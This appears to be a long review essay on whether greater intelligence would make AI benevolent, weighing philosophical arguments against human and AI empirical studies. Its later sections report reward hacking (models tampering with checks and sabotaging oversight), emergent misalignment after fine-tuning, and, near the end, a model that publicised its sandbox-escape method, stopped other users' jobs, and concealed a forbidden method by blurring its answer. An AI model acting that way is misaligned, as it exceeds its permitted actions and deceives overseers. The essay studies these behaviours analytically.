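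Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, takes moral realism as a possible source of good AI. She compares moral truths to mathematical ones and sees "a decent chance" that humans and AI would come to agree on them. But she holds that recognising an obligation doesn't force an agent to fulfil it. A free agent can break a moral law, though not a physical one, and we blame people for doing wrong because they have this freedom. She then concludes that an AI that was a real moral agent would depart from human values only where those values were mistaken. That doesn't follow, because on her own account such an agent could also see what was right and do something else.

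### The amoralist

A professor of ethics could write an excellent book on what we owe to strangers and always give hospitals good advice. She could also conclude that she ought to repay a loan, feel no inclination to do so, and keep the money. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist, and she is the standard counterexample to internalism. Some psychopaths may be real amoralists.

Strong internalists usually accept that people like the professor could exist, but deny that she sincerely judges that she ought to repay the loan. Some think she uses "ought" in inverted commas, to report what other people call obligatory, much as an atheist can report what a religion counts as sacrilege. Others think she isn't fully competent with moral words. On both views, her judgement doesn't count as a sincere moral judgement because it doesn't motivate her, and more intelligence would not change that.

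Dung builds his main reply on this. Strong internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, so we can't use it to predict what moral learning will do to a mind. Similarly, a cured patient is by definition no longer ill, but calling a patient cured doesn't make them well. Suppose a superintelligence tells us that killing is wrong and then turns us all into paperclips. A strong internalist can accept this story and add that the machine never really judged killing to be wrong, which Dung says "is not comforting."

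A machine without genuine moral judgements could still give better moral advice than any human, foresee the consequences of its actions and outwit everyone who tried to stop it. A defender could answer that such a machine lacks moral knowledge, and so isn't a superintelligence, but it would have these abilities whatever we called it.

A stronger form of internalism would escape Dung's reply. *Meta-ethics and AI* allows that the link between judgement and motivation might be metaphysical rather than conceptual. Perhaps grasping a moral fact changes what a mind wants, whatever it wanted before. If so, the professor has missed something and would repay the loan once she saw it. Häggström's premise is best read this way, and on this reading his conclusion follows. But the survey doesn't show how many internalists hold a view this strong. It is also hard to say what the professor has missed, since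 she can already explain better than anyone why she ought to pay.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that there are mind-independent truths about what people ought to do, and that we know many of them. Clarke-Doane (2026) replies in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that knowing such a truth, taken as a fact, "does not settle what to do". Even if the professor has missed nothing, she can accept as a fact that she ought to repay the loan and still ask herself whether to repay it. If Clarke-Doane is right, a superintelligence could finish studying morality and still have to decide what to do.

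### The case that reason reaches further

A forum essay, *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, defends the hope that a superintelligence would be good on the grounds that intelligence is general. Nobody expects a superintelligence to be a creationist, though we can imagine one, because the abilities that let it reason well about other subjects would also help it reason about evolution. The essay argues that it would be equally odd for a machine to reason superbly about means and not at all about ends. To take over the world, the machine would have to master mathematics, whose truths nobody can see or touch, and a mind that can discover those could presumably discover moral truths too. Evolution shaped humans to breed, yet general reasoning has led them to reject some of their evolved instincts.

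The essayist argues that a fully rational agent would act on what it knows to be right, using Parfit's example of a man who is indifferent to agony on future Tuesdays. If he were fully rational, he would lose this indifference on seeing that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. A fully rational machine would likewise see that happiness is worth more than paperclips, and would pursue it. If it had never felt pleasure, it might arrange to, as we might try an unfamiliar experience if many alien civilisations assured us that it was supremely good. It would then notice that the distinction between its own happiness and everyone else's was as arbitrary as the one between Tuesday and Wednesday. On this view, clever psychopaths don't refute the argument, because the reasoning about other people is difficult and because humans, unlike a fully rational machine, often fail to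 do what they see they have most reason to do.

The essayist puts the chance that realism is true at 85 per cent, the chance that the orthogonality thesis is true at about 50 per cent, and the chance of human extinction through AI at about 8 per cent.

The essay miscalculates the chance that realism is true. It uses a "realist's wager", according to which nothing matters if realism is false, so we lose nothing by assuming that it is true. The essayist gives the wager a 50 per cent chance of being sound. The chance that realism is false and the wager also fails is then 0.15 × 0.5, or 7.5 per cent, and the essay concludes that realism has a 92.5 per cent chance of being true. But 92.5 per cent is the chance that *either* realism is true *or* the wager is sound. Like Yudkowsky's argument of 1997, the wager is about how people should act when they don't know whether anything matters. It has no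 bearing on what a machine would do, because if there are no moral truths, the machine will not find any, whatever we have assumed. The argument should still use 85 per cent as the chance that realism is true.

Many philosophers would also say that things still matter if realism is false. Häggström cites Simon Blackburn, who thinks moral judgements express attitudes but is as certain as any realist that stamping on babies is wrong.

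The comparison with creationism supports the claim that a superintelligence would *know* any moral truths there are. The essay's readers mostly attacked the next step, that it would act on them. One wrote that "the genie knows, but doesn't care". Another imagined programmers who built an AI to discover the true norms and forgot to make it follow them. The essayist agreed that this step needs a separate premise, that moral truths motivate those who know them, and relied on the Tuesday case to support it.

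That case is weaker support than it seems. The man already cares about his future pain on the other six days, and reflection only shows him that the exception is arbitrary. Similarly, a clever egoist already cares about his own happiness and might come to see that he is nothing special. But a paperclip maker that has never cared about anyone's pain, including its own, has no such concern to extend. The argument gives some reason to expect reflection to widen the sympathies of a mind that has some, but it doesn't explain how a mind with none would acquire them.

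### Whether understanding pain is enough

David Pearce's *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* distinguishes the formal properties of a mind from its subjective properties, which include what its pain feels like. A "full-spectrum" superintelligence would grasp both. Pearce argues that a machine that grasped only the formal properties would miss an objective feature of the world, however well it did on intelligence tests.

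People with mirror-touch synaesthesia feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone else touched. Pearce argues that a mind with a perfected version of this ability would feel everyone's pain as its own, and so could not wantonly hurt anyone. In his view, sociopaths know that their victims suffer but do not fully understand that suffering. The rest of us have a milder form of the same deficiency, because natural selection favoured creatures that saw themselves as the centre of the world.

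If Pearce is right, benevolence is part of having an accurate picture of the world, and a mind that knew everything could hardly lack it. We can test this claim by imagining a torturer who was once tortured himself and remembers exactly what it was like. He knows that waiting for the next blow can be worse than the blow, so he makes his victims wait. His understanding of pain makes him a more effective torturer and doesn't restrain him at all.

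Pearce could reply that memory and imagination produce only a faint copy of the victim's agony, and that the torturer would stop if he felt all of it. Perhaps he would, but if understanding a pain means feeling it at full strength, people do not understand even their own past pains. A woman who had a kidney stone last year knows very well what it was like, though she feels nothing now. If memory like hers counts as understanding, the torturer understands his victim's pain and carries on anyway. Pearce could instead insist that understanding requires feeling the pain at full strength as it happens, but a machine could be vastly more capable than humans without doing so.

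Suppose we accept the demanding standard and wire the torturer to his victim, so that he feels everything the victim does. He badly wants the pain to stop. He could put down his instruments, but he could also cut the wire, take a drug that numbed only himself, or kill the victim quickly. Any of these would relieve him without requiring him to care about the victim. Benevolence would mean wanting the victim's pain to end even when the torturer couldn't feel it. A machine able to alter itself could always stop itself from feeling others' pain. It would lose some knowledge by doing so, but it might not mind if it valued knowledge only as a means to other things.

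Pearce accepts that an AI without consciousness could fill the universe with bliss or misery without knowing what it was doing. A reader, Gordon Worley, objected in the comments that humans feel empathy because they use the same mental machinery to model themselves and other people, and that a superintelligence might work differently. Another commenter defended Pearce but conceded that an unconscious AI could still take over the world, though it wouldn't count as full-spectrum. Denying that a dangerous machine has "full understanding" does not make it less dangerous, which is the same difficulty that strong internalism had with the professor.

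### Keeping good aims and acquiring them

Moral judgement may have more influence on an agent that already cares about others. Sekatskaya imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make people stop caring about babies, and perhaps even enjoy killing them. Someone who cares about babies will refuse it, even for a large reward and with no risk of punishment. She argues that an AI able to rewrite itself might likewise refuse to delete its concern for humans, provided it wholeheartedly identified with that concern and people respected it as an agent instead of coercing it.

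This plausibly explains how a good machine could stay good, but a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would refuse to be made compassionate for much the same reason.

People sometimes acquire concerns they lacked before, and Dung considers whether this shows that a machine would too. He suggests that humans' true final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which reflection does not change. Hunger strikers make this less convincing, since some starve to death for a cause, although they may still want to eat. He also replies that humans and AI systems are very different, and that intelligence may be tied to certain goals in humans but not in machines.

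He also says that overturning the orthogonality thesis would require showing that an agent cannot have, or cannot learn, certain abilities unless it has particular final goals. Reinforcement learning provides some evidence that abilities don't depend on goals in this way, because designers can train a system to do well on almost any reward function (the rule that scores what it does). The exceptions include rewards that come too rarely to learn from. Some systems trained to play video games have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever, which takes skill but achieves nothing the designers wanted.

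Video games are a narrow test, however, and it is not always clear that a system's reward function is its goal. Dung says his argument mostly answers objections to the orthogonality thesis and does less to support it directly. A wide range of rewards can train a system to play a game well, but he leaves open whether an equally wide range could produce the broad practical ability of a superintelligence. If only some rewards could, a superintelligence's abilities would limit which goals it could have, even if knowing moral truths didn't motivate anyone.

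## Whether learning to reason well also teaches concern for others

A superintelligence might turn out good because acquiring such broad abilities requires learning to care about others. This claim is weaker than the argument from moral truth, since it makes goodness likely rather than certain. Evidence about how minds learn can support or undermine it.

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) suggests a "root connection" between responding well to evidence and responding well to ethical considerations. If an AI developed both abilities through the same learning, removing its ethics would also damage much of its intelligence, whereas ethics that engineers added to a finished intelligence could be removed without that damage.

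His model is the human infant. A baby has to rely on her eyes and ears before she has any proof that they are reliable, because she can only test them by using them. She has to trust the people around her in the same way, and she learns from experience whom to trust less. To predict these people, she must also work out what they want and believe, which often differs from her own wants and beliefs. Something like ethics soon follows. In their second year, toddlers will try to help an adult stranger who is failing at a task, without encouragement or reward. Three- and four-year-olds resist a rule they think harmful or unfair, even from someone in authority, and can say why. Children who understand other minds better also tend to get on better with their peers.

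Railton sees signs of the same learning in adults. He asked his students about a runaway trolley that will kill five workers. In one version, you can stop it by beckoning a large man onto the track, where it will kill him. Between 60 and 70 per cent said you should not. In another, you can wave the five workers off the track, but a man standing beside it will follow the same gesture, step into the trolley's path and die. Between 70 and 90 per cent said you should wave. In both versions, acting saves five people and kills one. But most students would trust a roommate less for beckoning the man, while their trust would stay mostly the same if the roommate had waved to the workers. Railton concludes that moral intuition draws on our general ability to predict what people are like. He calls these classroom polls only suggestive, but brain imaging also supports his conclusion, because moral judgement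 relies on regions that we also use to remember, imagine the future and understand other people's thoughts.

All this supports a link between intelligence and moral understanding, but Dung replies that such understanding need not bring moral motivation. Understanding people helps swindlers as well as nurses. Railton argues, however, that manipulative people can do well by exploiting a community that others have built, but could not build one that learns as effectively. For example, self-driving cars that pool their data will learn to drive safely sooner than cars that each withhold it to gain an advantage.

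That is a good reason for machines to cooperate with someone, but not necessarily with us. Railton assumes that the machines start out curious and willing to trust by default, grow up among people as partners in learning, and continue to need other minds. He thinks even superintelligent machines should see that humans are worth more as partners than as "peons or fodder". This is plausible while we know things they don't. A machine that had learned everything we could teach it, and could make thousands of copies of itself to work with, would need us much less.

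Morari (2026) argues in *Intelligence Entails Ethics* that a paperclip maximiser is a logical contradiction. On this view, any machine able to reshape the world must understand that it depends on the world, and so will look after it. But a rancher depends on his cattle and looks after them until he sends them to slaughter. A machine that depended on power stations would have a reason to protect them, but it would have a reason to protect people only while it needed them to run the stations.

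### Working out a complicated goal

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, gives an argument that doesn't depend on anything like a childhood. He starts with how hard it is to specify a goal exactly. "Maximise paperclips", for example, doesn't settle whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody can use because all the paper and all the people have been turned into paperclips. No programmer could answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was.

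Petersen thinks a machine could learn its goals as people do, by filling in vague ones. A woman who wants a good life, for example, may spend years finding out what that would be for her. The objection is that if a machine revises its goal to meet some standard, that standard was apparently its real goal all along, which is what Häggström said about a paperclip maker that rose above paperclips. If it has no standard, the revision is arbitrary. The woman has no more basic goal to check her answers against, but she can ask whether her aims and beliefs fit together. Petersen thinks this standard, coherence, has enough content to guide the search but is too formal to count as a goal itself.

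Bostrom favours a method of this kind for teaching human values to an AI. The machine considers many possible utility functions, gives each a probability of being the right one, and takes the action *a* with the highest average value:

V(*a*) = Σ P(*Uᵢ*) × *Uᵢ*(*a*)

Suppose the machine thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that only usable paperclips count and a 40 per cent chance that all paperclips do. It could demolish a city to make 1,000,000 clips that nobody will ever use, worth 0.4 × 1,000,000, or 400,000. Or it could make 500,000 clips for customers, worth 500,000 on either view, so it spares the city. But if the city would yield 2,000,000 clips, demolishing it would be worth 800,000, and the machine would go ahead. Doubt about its goal makes the machine more careful, but it can still choose a harmful action if that action produces enough clips. The result also depends heavily on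 the probabilities, and Petersen admits that it is a mystery how designers could control them.

To get from coherence to ethics, Petersen returns to the man who doesn't care about agony on future Tuesdays. The philosopher Sharon Street imagined a woman like him, Hortense, who books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when the day comes and will try to cancel, so she might hire thugs to drag her to the clinic. Her present and future selves are working against each other, which Petersen takes to show that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves.

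The line between a future self and somebody else is blurred for software, because a program can be copied, split or merged. A machine built to make paperclips would see no real difference between its future self and a descendant that carried on its goal. Petersen argues that it would also see this continuity between itself and the people who gave it the goal. It would ask why they wanted paperclips and conclude that they wanted useful ones. Their goals are tied to other people's, so the machine would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals in forming its own, which Petersen says is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

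The weak step in Petersen's argument is the one from the machine's goal back to its designers' purposes. Knowing where a goal came from doesn't commit anyone to the purposes of whoever supplied it. A daughter whose parents raised her to take over the family brewery can understand exactly why they wanted that and still become a nurse. Petersen's machine would defer to its designers if it took its task to be finding out what they meant, but the designers would have to build it to see its task that way.

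Petersen acknowledges that his argument leaves much open. He cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's suggestion that a perfectly coherent Caligula could set out to maximise suffering. He also makes an exception for simple goals. If engineers specified a paperclip's alloy, shape and size precisely enough, the machine would have nothing left to learn, and we could be in serious trouble. He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

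### Values as a filter

Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that no mind could think effectively without values. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are roughly 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. No computer could examine them all, and the real world has far more possibilities than chess. A mind therefore has to ignore nearly everything, and its values determine what it notices. Natural selection gave animals these values. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Knowledge and values evolved together because both helped animals survive.

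This is a good reason to think that an intelligent agent needs *some* values, but those values need not be kind. A poacher's values, for example, make him good at spotting elephant tracks. Heylighen himself says that natural selection favours selfishness and a drive to dominate, so if machines acquired their values as animals did, we would have more reason to worry.

Heylighen is optimistic about language models because they don't have to keep themselves alive or compete for food, and companies select them for being useful. They also learn what is relevant from human writing, which is full of human values. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model is very unlikely to continue with "OK". He thinks that, for the same reason, a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest people as a raw material.

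But human writing also includes propaganda, thrillers and advice on committing fraud. A model that predicts text learns what usually comes next in a given context, and sometimes that is something cruel. Heylighen acknowledges that a model trying to save someone's job might look for material to blackmail the boss, and he relies on further training to prevent this. His argument also assumes that future machines will keep getting most of their values from human text. A machine that learned mostly by trial and error, with rewards for results, might learn quite different values.

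### Intelligence and conduct in people

If intelligence and concern for others grow together, people who have more of one should tend to have more of the other. Railton cites research finding that psychopaths have serious deficits in attention, impulse control, and the ability to foresee bad outcomes for themselves and others.

Studies of general intelligence give little support to the idea that learning to reason well also teaches concern for others. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples, with 10,313 people in total, to compare intelligence with psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). Clever people might exploit others more because they can get away with it, or less clever people might do so because they can't succeed in other ways. The data supported neither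 idea. The average correlations ranged from 0.03 to −0.05, and none was statistically significant. A correlation of −0.05 would account for 0.25% of the variation between people.

The review excluded prisoners and psychiatric patients, among whom severe psychopathy is more common, and many of its measures relied on self-reports. *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (2019), a later meta-analysis by Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell, did find a negative correlation between intelligence and psychopathy, but it was only −0.07. Emotionally cold people tended to have slightly lower intelligence, while people with the charming, manipulative traits of psychopathy tended to have slightly higher intelligence. The correlation with antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis based largely on persistent rule-breaking, was −0.13.

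The pattern is clearer for crime. *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) linked the military cognitive test scores of about 700,000 Swedish men to their criminal records. Men with lower scores were more likely to have a conviction for violence, with a regression coefficient of −0.19. The coefficient shrank to −0.10 when full brothers, who share parents and usually a home, were compared, so family background seems to explain nearly half of the association. Some of the rest may reflect how easily the police catch a man, or how much he has to lose by going to prison, rather than how much he cares about his victims.

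Experiments on cooperation help distinguish concern for others from self-interested calculation. Many use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each can gain by defecting whatever the other does. Garett Jones (2008), in *Are Smarter Groups More Cooperative?*, compared results from repeated versions of the game at American universities. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average SAT score, a measure of academic ability. These averages describe whole universities, which also differ in many other ways.

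Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) avoided that problem in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* by grouping participants according to their scores on a reasoning test. The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups began with similar rates of cooperation, but over many rounds the higher-scoring groups came close to full cooperation, while cooperation declined in the others. This difference disappeared when each game was likely to end soon, so that there was less future cooperation to protect. The higher-scoring players were better at seeing when cooperation would benefit them. A society of people with that skill might be pleasant to live in, but the skill gives us little reason to expect good treatment from someone who has nothing to gain from us.

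### Ethics professors

Perhaps general intelligence matters less than careful thought about morality. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) tested this in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*. They surveyed several hundred American professors (ethicists, other philosophers and non-philosophers) about behavior such as voting, giving to charity, calling their mothers and answering students' emails. They checked some of the answers against direct evidence.

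The ethicists held stricter views on some questions but did not behave clearly better on any. Sixty per cent of them thought it was bad to regularly eat the meat of mammals, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. But 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 45 per cent of the non-philosophers, a difference that was not statistically significant. When Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner (2019) repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries, they got similar results, except that the ethicists reported eating less meat than the other professors.

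Moral argument can still change what people do. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, assigned university students to discuss the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. Afterwards, the share of campus food purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent among students who had discussed meat, and stayed at 52 per cent among the others. The effect is encouraging for one class, though most of the meat-eating continued.

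These studies compare people who are all fairly clever, so they are evidence about moral reflection, not about intelligence in general. But a superintelligence that was good because it reasoned well about ethics would need a much stronger connection between reasoning and conduct than professional ethicists seem to have.

### Reason and moral progress

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that violence has declined over the centuries, and that an "escalator of reason" is one of the causes. In his account, as people learned to reason more abstractly, they found it harder to justify putting their own interests above other people's, and harder to defend practices such as slavery and judicial torture. He connects this with the large rise in intelligence test scores during the twentieth century.

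Critics dispute both the decline and its explanation. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts*, argue that very large wars are so rare that the period since 1945 is too short to establish a trend. The philosopher John Gray points to modern revolutionaries who regarded their mass violence as rational and scientific. Even if Pinker is right about the trend, the effect of reasoning is hard to isolate because states, trade, literacy and wealth were also changing, and he credits several of these too.

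Pinker's argument also might not extend to a superintelligence. He says reason leads to non-violence among people who care about their own well-being and live with others who can help or hurt them. A man who wants his neighbours not to rob him has to offer them a reason that applies to him as well. A superintelligence might have nothing to fear from its neighbours, so it might not need to offer them such a reason.

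### From people to machines

Even a strong correlation between intelligence and kindness in people would be weak evidence about machines. Nearly all people have similarly structured brains and some capacity for sympathy, were looked after as infants, and depend on others throughout their lives. Because the people in studies of human intelligence share most of this background, any link found between intelligence and kindness may not hold for a machine that lacks it.

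Correlations found in humans may also have causes that machines lack. A healthy childhood and a good school can raise a person's test scores and improve their conduct, so the two may go together even if neither causes the other. The studies cover only the human range of ability, so they are a poor guide to minds far beyond it.

The best reply is that today's AI models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, in which people comfort one another, complain of unfairness and explain why cruelty is wrong. A model could pick up some of the results of a human upbringing without having had one. This makes it easier to imagine the social learning Railton describes happening in a machine.

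A model can read about sympathy without having it. Heylighen says that models have "acquired preferences" without the bodily drives that make human values persist, so these preferences might be easier to change. Models also learn to write both letters of condolence and convincing ransom notes from the same reading, and a more capable model will probably write both better. Which one it writes will depend largely on how its makers have trained it.

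## Whether more capable AI models behave better

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. This gives the model most of its knowledge but doesn't make it helpful or harmless. A model with only this training might continue an angry letter in an even angrier tone. In the second stage, developers show the model examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning to reward answers that people or other AI models rate highly.

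*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a weakness of this later stage. Everything people value has to fit into a simple signal, often a single score, and a model may raise the score without doing what its makers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model that earns a reward whenever its program passes a set of checks may learn to tamper with the checks.

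We can see how much later training matters when developers leave some of it out. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose developers had removed the examples of refusing harmful requests, so it had learned to answer every request. It scored 7 per cent on a test of malicious, illegal or unethical answers, partly because it suggested suicide to a vulnerable user. Most of its answers were still decent, but its developers had trained it to be helpful, so it doesn't show how a model would behave with no later training.

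A newer model has usually had different training from its predecessor as well as having greater ability. If it behaves better, the training may be the reason. It also matters what "better" means, because researchers measure three things:

- how well a model judges moral questions
- how often it behaves well in tests
- how much harm it can do when it behaves badly

As AI models become more capable, their knowledge of right and wrong, how often they misbehave, and how much harm they do may not all improve together. A junior clerk who takes £5 from the petty cash every month knows that stealing is wrong. If she becomes finance director and steals only once in ten years, she is behaving better, but that one theft could ruin the company.

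### Knowing and doing

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared moral knowledge with conduct in chat models. ("Safetywashing" is their name for passing off gains in ability as gains in safety.) They combined each model's results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then calculated how strongly the scores correlated with the models' results on various safety tests. A correlation of 1 would mean that the more capable model always did better, and −1 that it always did worse.

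| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

The correlation between models' general ability and their scores on ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, is about as high as the one between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that cover much the same material. So the researchers learned little from ETHICS that they couldn't have learned by testing general ability. The more capable models did worse on the two tests of conduct.

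The MACHIAVELLI result is the weaker of the two because the models' scores on that test differed very little. The sycophancy result is harder to dismiss. Ren and colleagues found nearly the same correlation, −0.66, among base models, which have not had the later training that makes a chatbot. This suggests that the correlation is not just a result of developers training their best chat models to please people.

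All these models are now old, and some were tiny even by the standards of their time, so the results are weak evidence about the systems of 2026. But they show that a group of AI models can get better at recognising what is right while getting worse at doing it. By contrast, the ethics professors in Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey behaved about as well as their colleagues.

### Whether models have values

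A model could pass a moral exam without caring about anything. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for something more like values by asking models what they preferred. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and told them to answer only "A" or "B". Each pair appeared in both orders to offset any tendency to choose "A" regardless of the outcome.

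The researchers then checked whether a single set of utilities could explain a model's choices. They gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has an average utility of 1.5, *y* has 0.5, and both variances are 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. If no set of utilities predicts the answers well, the model has no consistent preferences of this kind.

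Larger models fitted the formula better. They also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models had them in under 1 per cent. Their preferences also predicted some of their answers to open questions. When Mazeika and colleagues asked questions such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

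Häggström's reply to Müller and Cannon left open whether a trained system's goals would be too muddled to resist change. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's own preferences had been reversed. Larger models were more opposed to such futures when the reversal affected something they strongly preferred. This is roughly what Bostrom predicts of an agent with settled goals, though the models only expressed a preference and did nothing to protect their values.

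Consistent values can still be bad. An AI that consistently pursued only making paperclips would pass every one of these tests for consistency. Larger models were generally more averse to gaining power by force, which is encouraging. But GPT-4o appeared to value its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and to be willing to lose about ten American lives to save one Japanese life. If asked directly, the same model might deny valuing one country's people above another's.

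The figure of ten lives is less reliable than it seems. Mazeika and colleagues calculated it by fitting a curve, U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*, to the utility of saving *N* lives in each country. If *a* is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is *e* raised to the power of the difference in *b* divided by *a*. If the difference in *b* is 0.5, one Japanese life is worth about 1.6 American lives when *a* is 1, but about 12 when *a* is 0.2. A small *a* means that the model hardly responds to the number of lives. So an alarming exchange rate could come from a mild preference for one country combined with a poor sense of quantity. That would still be a defect in a machine making decisions about lives, but it would not be contempt for Americans.

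The models' values also became more alike as the models grew. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this happened because the models learned from overlapping text. This is more likely than that the models were all discovering moral truth, since they valued an American at a tenth of a Japanese person, which few moral realists would accept. They also propose a way to retrain a model so that its values match those of a simulated citizens' assembly. In their trial, this reduced political bias, including in situations outside the training, so even fairly consistent values can be changed by retraining.

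### How easily good conduct can be undone

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw, expecting it to become a bad programmer at worst. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that, on questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes suggested violence as a way to make quick money, told users to electrocute themselves, or recommended getting rid of humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

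The best-known rate, 20 per cent of answers, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 6 per cent on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. The effect did not appear when the training code was secure. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that it also did not appear when the code was insecure but the request gave an educational reason for it. So the flawed code alone can't have caused the effect. It seems to matter whether the training answers look like the work of someone deceiving the user.

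Wang and colleagues found evidence for this explanation inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into millions of simpler features, and looked for features that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. The most influential one corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned versions behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the likely origins of similar features in four other models and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

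Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand examples of bad work can be enough to make it act like the villains in its original training data. The examples don't have to involve code. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on bad advice about car maintenance and then asked it for ways to make money fast, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

Schreiber and Goldstein's results run counter to the expectation that more capable models would resist this kind of corruption because they should be better at seeing that a lesson about code is only about code. They fine-tuned 12 open models on both secure and insecure code, then asked them to complete sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The large Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

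Only two of the 12 models became clearly worse both times the researchers trained them, and both had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Across all the models, including GPT-4o, larger models tended to show more damage (a correlation of 0.67). In a separate experiment, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found that four large models, including the newer GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5, behaved worse after training on insecure code.

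A correlation based on 13 models is imprecise, and size is only a rough guide to ability. Most of the damage is also avoidable. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that it usually learned to write insecure code before its other answers deteriorated. Stopping early preserved an average of 93 per cent of the skill without the wider misbehaviour. When Wang and colleagues gave 200 examples of harmless work to a corrupted GPT-4o, its malicious answers disappeared. Good conduct was easily lost and restored without the model having to become more or less intelligent.

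Reward hacking is a more realistic danger than training on bad car advice, because developers have little reason to give a model bad advice but may reward cheating by accident. Wang and colleagues found that a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not malicious in general. Domingues and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, also from 2025, as showing that reward hacking led to broader misalignment in the kind of training companies use for their products. The two results differ on how far the misbehavior spreads, but both suggest that a model can learn dishonesty while learning to succeed at its tasks.

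### Better behaved and more dangerous

In April 2026, Anthropic described its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as by a wide margin the best-aligned it had released, but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the model, explains this by comparing mountain guides. A veteran guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire her for harder climbs, so they may be in more danger with her.

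Suppose an older model does 1,000 tasks a day and makes a harmful mistake in 1 per cent of them, and each mistake costs £10. The expected damage is

1,000 × 0.01 × £10 = £100 a day.

A newer model makes such a mistake in only 0.1 per cent of its tasks. But because it is so good, its owners give it 10,000 tasks a day and the passwords to their servers, where a mistake costs £1,000. The expected damage is now

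10,000 × 0.001 × £1,000 = £10,000 a day.

In a hypothetical example, a newer model behaves ten times better than an older one but does a hundred times as much damage. Anthropic bases its own assessment on the same reasons: more capable models can do more harm when they go wrong, they work in ways that are harder for people to follow, and people supervise them less closely because they usually do well.

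Anthropic's staff saw several cases of a model doing more than it was asked. In one test, an earlier version of Mythos Preview had instructions to break out of a secure computer and send the researcher a message. It succeeded, but it also posted details of its method on several public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. Another time, a researcher asked it to stop one job on a shared server, and it stopped everybody's similar jobs despite warnings to be careful.

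Earlier versions also occasionally hid what they had done. One accidentally obtained the exact answer to a question by a forbidden method, then reasoned that its final answer should not look too accurate. Attempts to conceal rule-breaking occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions during internal testing, and Anthropic found no clear cases in the final version. Anthropic thinks the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks and had no hidden goal, which is reassuring about its motives, but the people whose jobs it stopped still lost their work.

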